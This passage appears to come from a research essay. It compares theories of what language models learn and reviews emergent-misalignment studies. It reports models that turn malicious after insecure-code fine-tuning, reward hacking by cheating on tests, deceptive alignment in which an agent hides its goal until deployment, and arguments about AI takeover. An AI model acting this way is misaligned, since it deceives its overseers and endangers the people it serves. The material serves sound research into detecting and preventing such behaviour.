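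On the shoggoth view, the bias arises because the network itself has come to share the Assistant's preferences. On the author view, the network has learned to predict stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like. On the operating system view, the Assistant's traits have spread to other text the model writes, including the user's message. Marks and colleagues say their observations overall give little evidence for one view over another, but they count the coin flips as evidence against the extreme view that a post-trained model is still purely a predictor.

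A general aversion to harmful text might also explain part of the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when Marks and colleagues gave it the opening of a document with instructions for making anthrax, even outside the chat format. In the coin-flip example, "tails" leads towards a harmful program. To separate the two explanations, researchers could use tasks the Assistant dislikes only because they are dull, or have the coin decide something between two strangers in a novel. If the bias appeared in the novel too, it would be harder to attribute to an aversion to harm or to the chat format.

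The base model's even split shows only that it didn't share the post-trained Assistant's preferences, or at least didn't act on them here. Anthropic chose the tasks to match those preferences, and a base model might have other aims or none. A psychologist who didn't care about dice or poison would also report a fair coin.

### Disputes over the persona selection model

One commenter on LessWrong complained that many of the results Marks and colleagues cite would also have supported the persona selection model if they had come out the other way. The main example was *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained to write insecure code also starts to express harmful aims. If the model had stayed harmless, the commenter argued, supporters could have said that most people who write insecure code are well-meaning but unskilled. A coauthor replied that the insecure code in the training examples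 looked deliberate. The commenter wanted predictions made in advance. Researchers could make some for the coin-flip experiment by writing down what each view predicts for strangers in a novel before running the test.

Critics also doubt that personas will explain models after much more reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that a network can learn to pursue goals without a persona. Networks that started with random parameters have become superhuman at chess and Go through reinforcement learning, without seeing any human games. But Marks and colleagues expect a language model to reuse the characters it has already learned, because this is simpler than building a new agent, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes. Their impression, which is not based on a measurement, is also that the persona selection model didn't become a worse predictor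 during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model as roughly true but argues that it will fail for artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than any person. The training text contains no examples of a real superintelligence, so reinforcement learning would force the language model to extrapolate from the Assistant. People also change as they learn, but by a different process, so the essay argues that there is no reason to expect the result to share the values people would reach on reflection.

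The essay gives an example of reasoning that depends little on any persona. A model can propose an answer, write "wait", propose another and then choose the best. A persona can affect which answers the model proposes and which one it chooses, but the loop doesn't need a persona. If reinforcement learning mainly improves the loop, the model could become much more capable without the added ability coming from any character. The original versions of all five accounts don't cover this possibility, since they describe what a model learns from imitation.

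One commenter on the essay expected motives from earlier training to persist as a model became more capable. The commenter worried instead about an Assistant that only pretended to be good until it had enough power. The dangerous aims would then belong to the persona itself, without any need for a separate agent.

### Cohen and Hutter's safety argument

Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced imitator of humans would be very unlikely to take control of humanity and let it die out, because hardly anyone would do that and the imitator would act much as people do. The claim about people holds whichever account of the imitator is right, but the choice of account matters for the claim that the imitator would act like them, because a model can predict its training text well and still imitate people badly in an unfamiliar situation.

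The lookup-table account gives the argument the most support, since every routine the model could run is a model of some person or group. The model could still exceed human skill by combining what those people know. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* describes a computer that learns from two people with different areas of expertise. It matches each of them in their own area and beats both on questions that fall between the two areas. Its answers may not resemble those of any one person, but nothing in this process gives it inhuman motives. The latent-space account gives similar support as long as the model stays near the points that represent the authors it learned from. A point far from these might correspond to a character unlike any human.

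If the constraint account is right, an advanced imitator might not imitate people well. Cohen and Hutter discuss a related 2019 argument by David Krueger that "do this as well as possible" can be a simpler rule to learn than "do this as a person would", and that the best way to reach a goal typically involves seizing control. They reply that a model has to fit all its training text, and that it would be cumbersome to act like a person in most contexts and perfectly in a few. But on the constraint account, the human limits are the exceptions, so a model could fit all its training text and still lack those limits in an unfamiliar context.

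Cohen and Hutter also point out that no human action in the training text looks like a plan that begins by taking over the world. This part of their reply still holds against the constraint account, because the idealised ability in that account doesn't come with a goal. A model without its limits might be an unusually good chemist or programmer and still have the motives of the person it was imitating.

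On the meta-reasoner and psychologist accounts, the model should imitate unfamiliar people better, which helps Cohen and Hutter. But these accounts also put a powerful reasoner inside the model, and its aims become the main concern. Cohen and Hutter take an argument about such aims from a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky. Good prediction can require choosing what to think about, and those choices serve the goal of accurate prediction. Most goals are easier to achieve with control over humanity's resources, so, according to the argument, whatever makes the choices will try to gain that control.

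Cohen and Hutter reply that whatever makes those choices needs a model of what the choices affect. In the simplest model, they affect only the computation that produces the prediction. A more complicated model includes the computer on Earth through which the choices could affect the outside world. Both models fit everything that has happened so far, because no choice has visibly affected anything outside the computation before the computation finished. The simple model is also enough for making predictions, so the system has no reason to look for a way to affect the outside world.

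Their reply is weaker if the psychologist account is right. A mind with human-like tools would already be able to think about someone who is in a particular place and acts on the world, and the training text describes language models and the computers that run them. Cohen and Hutter agree that a good predictor must know a lot about Earth, but argue that linking its own choices to that knowledge always adds complexity. No one knows how much it would add in a real network.

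The psychologist account also complicates Cohen and Hutter's reply to the argument about *deceptive alignment*. They adapt the argument from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. In it, an agent inside the network has its own goal and knows that it is in training. It imitates people well so that training won't change it, then pursues its goal once people start using the model. Cohen and Hutter reply that the agent's only useful work during training is to approve the output of whatever does the imitating. Something that always approves could do the same job, so training should replace the agent with it.

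On the psychologist account, however, the same mind does the imitating, so there is no idle supervisor to replace. Cohen and Hutter consider a version of this case, in which the same parameters imitate people and decide whether to imitate them. They expect those parameters to specialise gradually in imitation, just as a network trained to identify both images and sounds would get worse at sounds if its training continued with images alone. But the comparison assumes that the agent's aims don't help it to imitate. If the psychologist understood people's wishes partly by having wishes of its own, training might preserve those wishes. This is a conjecture, and Cohen and Hutter don't claim their own argument is conclusive either.

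Another of Cohen and Hutter's replies depends on how well a model keeps to a character's limits. Gwern suggested in 2022 that an imitator might come to treat its text as the story of a superintelligence that seizes control, and then continue the story. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author could describe such a takeover but couldn't write a plan that would really work, so a good imitation of that author couldn't either. On the lookup-table account, the model would have only the novelist's ability. On the constraint, meta-reasoner and psychologist accounts, it might have much more ability and would have to hold it back. An assistant can fail to do this, as GPT-4o did when it let later events into Harry Potter's answers, although knowing how a story ends is far easier than planning a takeover.

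The coin-flip experiment is a small example of an assistant failing the standard that Cohen and Hutter's argument depends on. A real user's coin lands heads about half the time, so anyone who read enough of Claude Sonnet 4.5's continuations could tell them apart from messages written by people. The base model's continuations would pass that particular test.

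## What fine-tuning shows about the learned algorithm

The coin-flip experiment shows that later training can change even how a model continues a user's message. The five accounts differ on how far such changes can go. The table compares van Merwijk and Skalse's predictions and applies them to two invented cases. In one, engineers fine-tune a base model on a few hundred expert answers to chemistry questions, and in the other, on programs with security holes that nobody asked for.

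| Account | General prediction | After expert chemistry answers | After unrequested security holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup-table | Little change: a slightly different human | Writes like a chemist it already represents, gaps included | Writes worse code, or switches to another stored person with a different character |
| Latent-space | Movement among human-like points | Gains what chemists tend to know and may lose what they don't | Takes on other traits that go with writing such code |
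| Constraint | Quick release of pooled ability, at least in specific contexts | Loses its limits in chemistry, but perhaps not in law | Changes how it writes code and little else |
| Meta-reasoner and psychologist | The imagined author can become someone who knows everything and plans well | Treats the author as an expert, perhaps in law too | Treats the author as careless or malicious on every subject |

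Several groups have studied a real counterpart of the second case since 2025. Their experiments show a lot about how fine-tuning changes a model's character, but much less about how it changes the model's ability.

### Training examples as evidence about the author

Marks and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a form of conditioning, in which each training example is evidence about the Assistant. They ask what sort of character would give that reply to that request, and predict that training will make the Assistant more like that character. In one experiment they cite, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states. Bird names aren't directly related to the number of states, but someone who used those names probably lived in the nineteenth century, when the country had fewer states.

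Under Bayes' rule, such evidence could add up quickly. Suppose a model starts with three possible characters for the Assistant: a careful programmer (98.9% probable), a careless one (1%) and a malicious one (0.1%). Asked for an ordinary program, the careful programmer leaves a security hole 1% of the time, the careless one 20% and the malicious one 80%. After one insecure program, the three weights are 0.989 × 0.01, 0.01 × 0.2 and 0.001 × 0.8. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the second row of the table, and repeating the calculation gives the rest.

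| Insecure programs so far | Careful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 77.9% | 15.8% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 35.1% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 13.5% | 86.3% |

Suppose the malicious programmer gives harmful answers to half of all unrelated questions and the other two characters never do. The rate of harmful answers then rises from 0.05% to 43% after three examples, although none of the examples contained a harmful answer to an unrelated question. Now suppose the user had asked for insecure code to show to a class. All three characters might supply it 90% of the time. Every weight would then be multiplied by the same number, and rescaling would return the weights to their original values, so the same code would be no evidence about character.

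Actual fine-tuning adjusts parameters a little at a time and doesn't carry out this calculation. It can also fit the insecure code in ways that have nothing to do with character. The calculation therefore predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

### Insecure code and the toxic persona

Emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025, is a real change of this kind. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests to which the assistant always replied with insecure code, without any warning. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

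Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One had secure code in reply to the same requests. The other had the same insecure code, but the users asked for it and gave a legitimate reason. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned, and this is the result one would expect if the examples act as evidence about the author.

The size of the effect depends heavily on which questions are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues' rate of 20% comes from eight questions chosen afterwards because their answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

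In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked inside GPT-4o for the changed character. They first produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Safety training didn't explain the effect, because a version of GPT-4o that hadn't been trained to refuse harmful requests became misaligned in the same way.

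To find what had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. They took three steps:

1. They compared the average activity of 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 that had risen most.
2. They steered GPT-4o with each of these to see which ones caused misalignment.
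3. They looked up the texts on which the ten most effective features were most active.

Wang and colleagues named the strongest feature the "toxic persona" because it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Its activity rose more in every misaligned model they examined than in any aligned one.

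Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm. Models trained on obviously bad advice gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly bad advice, and their "sarcasm in fiction" feature was more active. This fits a posterior that is spread over several characters, since someone who says you should never see a doctor may well be joking.

Wang and colleagues found a similar effect with reinforcement learning. When they rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, it became misaligned. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a whole reply to imitate, so they suggest that the training may have drawn on a representation the model already had. The phrase "bad boy persona" sometimes appeared in the retrained model's written reasoning.

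If such characters come from next-token training, researchers should be able to find their sources in the training data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) searched a million web documents from an open training corpus for text linked to the features that cause misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. Steering aligned models with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

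### Whether the character existed before fine-tuning

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compares the conditioning view with a simpler one, in which parameter changes that help with insecure code happen to affect unrelated behaviour too. He looked for a representation of character in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave the model the same replies twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as careful. Because the replies were identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker.

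He did this in four unrelated fields, and the resulting sets of directions overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random sets. Removing the shared directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tune cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random set of the same size made no difference. Adding the shared directions to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that one can prevent the broader misalignment while still teaching that behaviour.

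Nadaf also divided a fixed number of bad examples among four fields, which produced more broad misalignment than the combined effects of training on each field separately. Conditioning explains this well, because bad medical advice alone could come from a quack, but someone who gives bad advice in all four fields is more likely to mean harm.

Other results in the same work are less favourable to the conditioning view. At the first training step, insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers only about 7% harder than the same code with an educational purpose, and text from ordinary chats pushed harder than either. Models trained on the educational code gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for those trained on the insecure code, which is the reverse of what Betley and colleagues found. Nadaf used a single, already post-trained model, so his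 directions may not come from next-token training.

### Inoculation prompting

If a bad example does damage because of what it implies about the author, a different explanation for the example should reduce the damage. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour to the training conversations, then leaving it out when the model was used. In one simple test, the model was GPT-4.1 and the training data were answers to mathematics problems in capitalised Spanish. Each training conversation began with "You always speak in Spanish". Without the instruction, the trained model used capitals but still answered in English.

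For insecure code, the added instruction was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Schreiber and Goldstein report that it reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%. The inoculated models still learned to write insecure code. An instruction describing an assistant whose code often contains subtle errors also worked, but a similarly worded placebo that didn't mention errors did not.

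In the worked example, the instruction already states that this author is malicious, so the insecure code is not evidence about the Assistant in other contexts. Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the behaviour less surprising, so there is less pressure for training to change the whole model. They tested this by teaching a small model that Alice answers in capitals and Bob in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned them.

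Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, studied the same technique in four other settings, including programs that cheat on tests and assistants that agree with a user's mistakes. They found that the instructions that brought out the bad behaviour most strongly before training usually gave the best protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

Wichers and colleagues' result for the base model Qwen 2 7B is harder to explain. The model never cheated when instructed to, yet the same instructions protected it during training. The instructions may have made cheating more likely but still too rare to appear in samples, though the researchers report no test of this. The exact wording could also matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

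### Replications and rival explanations

Emergent misalignment is less common than the first results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models with 240 sentence openings on subjects such as deception, power and violence. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code than on secure code in both of two training runs. Three others did so in one run. Two of these were base models, which is weak evidence that the effect can occur without post-training. Larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment.

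Misalignment also appeared late. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment became detectable, so Schreiber and Goldstein attribute it to training for too long. The conditioning view might still explain the delay, even though it treats the first example as evidence about the author, because steady evidence can change behaviour suddenly. If the probability of a malicious Assistant starts at one in a million and its odds double at regular intervals, the probability is only 0.1% after ten doublings but 51% after twenty. The coding behaviour could come first if an Assistant that only writes bad code was more probable to begin with. Schreiber and Goldstein's results don't establish this explanation.

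#### Misalignment that depends on context

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. The rate rose to 25.0% when they prompted it to format its answer as a Python string, as if it were filling in code.

Conditioning can account for this too. Insecure code is equally likely from an author who is malicious everywhere and from one who is malicious only when programming, so the code alone doesn't help us tell them apart, but helpful conversations do. If the author who is malicious everywhere would give a helpful reply half the time and the other always would, ten helpful replies reduce the odds of the first by a factor of about a thousand.

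Misalignment could depend on superficial details of the prompt. After training on a mixture of good recipes and poisonous fish recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who was bored on a road trip. The educational control also did not fully prevent misalignment. GPT-4.1 trained on that dataset was almost never misaligned on the standard questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt resembled the educational requests.

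In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) explain the spread of harmful behavior by similarity to the training data and reject the idea of a general evil persona. Before the harmful fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activations on each test prompt were from its average activations on the training prompts. Test prompts closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, and the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only told to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

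Li and colleagues also found that misalignment fell by 52.5% on average when they presented the same content as code instead of advice. Directions taken from one model didn't always transfer to another. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

The main correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts any single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts before computing it and reported the layer that gave the best result. In three of their four datasets, nearby prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. Still, the findings are strong evidence against a single switch that makes the whole model evil. They fit an Assistant whose character depends on the context. Distance can predict which prompts will get harmful answers,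 but it doesn't explain why training on bad car advice should produce answers about bank robbery in particular.

#### Other ways to fit the same examples

The effect of fine-tuning depends on the training method as well as the data. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compared small adapters with fine-tuning of the whole model on identical insecure code. Small adapters made Qwen2.5 models take on the misaligned persona, while full fine-tuning moved them in the opposite direction. The paper proposes that a small adapter has little capacity, so it learns to predict the code by changing the persona, which takes the least capacity. On this account, full fine-tuning has enough capacity to build a separate circuit for insecure code without changing the persona.

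Another possibility is that harmful fine-tuning damages the mechanism that keeps characters distinct. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes this collapse from a change in which character the Assistant resembles. It proposes a test that combines harmful fine-tuning with a second objective that rewards the model for continuing to answer questionnaires differently as different personas. If the Assistant still became harmful while the personas stayed distinct, collapse would not be necessary for the effect.

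### Which accounts predict the spread

Fine-tuning on a narrow behaviour changes other behaviours when one representation of the author affects them all. The latent-space account predicts this most directly, because a move along one direction changes everything that varied with it in training. The lookup-table account predicts it only if fine-tuning makes the model select a different stored person. If fine-tuning instead edits part of one routine's code, the rest of that routine should stay the same, and the result should be the slightly different human that van Merwijk and Skalse describe.

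The constraint account gives no particular reason to expect a model fine-tuned on insecure code to praise Nazis. The limits it describes are limits on ability that belong to particular groups and contexts, and praising Nazis requires no extra ability. The behavior's dependence on context looks like what the account describes, but the account needs a separate representation of character to explain why fine-tuning on insecure code leads to malice.

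Both the meta-reasoner and the psychologist should draw conclusions about a whole person from a few clues, and both should notice when a user's request explains those clues. An experiment that Marks and colleagues cite also suggests that a model has some ability to apply facts about a character. After training on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, a model answered in German when told to be Pangolin, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

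Other results don't look like careful reasoning about people. Tan and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. A good psychologist wouldn't take such tastes as a sign of malice. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character. The model often claimed to be Hitler when a later prompt told it never to adopt an unexpected character, so the words this prompt shared with the training prompt evidently mattered more than its meaning.

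If undesirable replies of many kinds lie in roughly the same direction in a space, that would explain the recorder solos better than an inference about motives would. These experiments therefore favour the location claim, but they don't support the partition claim because they concern character rather than ability.

### Bringing out an ability or building one

*Elicitation* means bringing out an ability already in the model's parameters. The accounts differ most over ability, so the chemistry case would be the more informative test. If training a base model on a few hundred chemistry answers also made it much better at law, that would suggest the training had changed the imagined author into a generally learned person. Improvement in chemistry alone would fit the constraint account, but also ordinary learning from the examples.

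Wichers and colleagues provide a small but clear case of elicitation. They trained Qwen 2 7B only on programs that passed a given test by storing its answer and failed on other inputs. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training, even though the examples contained no general solutions to copy. Wichers and colleagues think the model learned to follow instructions and write proper code, which let it use what it already knew. The ability was ordinary programming, well within human limits.

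Quick changes can also point to elicitation, although speed can be misleading. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on only 120 examples of secure code, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Using 120 correct health answers instead left 0.5% misaligned, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code. So few examples could hardly have taught good behaviour from scratch. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found similarly fast recovery in its own experiments, then traced most of it to differences in the length of the training replies.

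A stricter test would limit how much new information training can add. An adapter with a thousand parameters can probably store only a few thousand bits, which is less than a page of text. If training such an adapter turned a model into an expert chemist, nearly all the chemistry must have been in the model already. Researchers could run the same test with a newly invented cipher, which the model's original training text could not have explained. If the adapter succeeded with chemistry and failed with the cipher, that would help separate stored ability from new learning, as long as the cipher wasn't a harder task.

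Reinforcement learning needs a different test, because it rewards answers that the model has produced itself. Researchers can let the base model try each problem many times. If it has a probability p of success on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a thousand attempts. If it solves the same problem on the first attempt after fine-tuning, the training may only have made a rare answer common.

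Long problems make the distinction less clear. Suppose a proof has 40 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the proof about once in a trillion attempts, so nobody would see it succeed. If training raised the success rate of each step to 95%, the model would complete the proof about 13% of the time. One could describe this as a new ability to prove the theorem or as more reliable use of 40 old abilities.

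The same difficulty arises with results that almost no human author could produce. Suppose a post-trained system proves a theorem that mathematicians have tried and failed to prove. This would count against the claim that the trained system is strictly limited to human ability, since nobody who contributed to its training text had managed the proof. But it would not show that the base model could already prove the theorem. Reinforcement learning may have built new skills, as it did for Go. The system could also have succeeded by reasoning at length in writing, or by using a program to check thousands of attempts.

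A lookup table of human mathematicians could therefore describe the base model correctly but the system built from it poorly. Researchers with access to the base version of the same system could test this by giving it the proof up to each difficult step and sampling many continuations. If the right step appeared regularly, the base model already had much of the ability. If a crucial step never appeared in millions of samples, the ability more likely came from later training, although a badly chosen prompt could also have kept the step from appearing.
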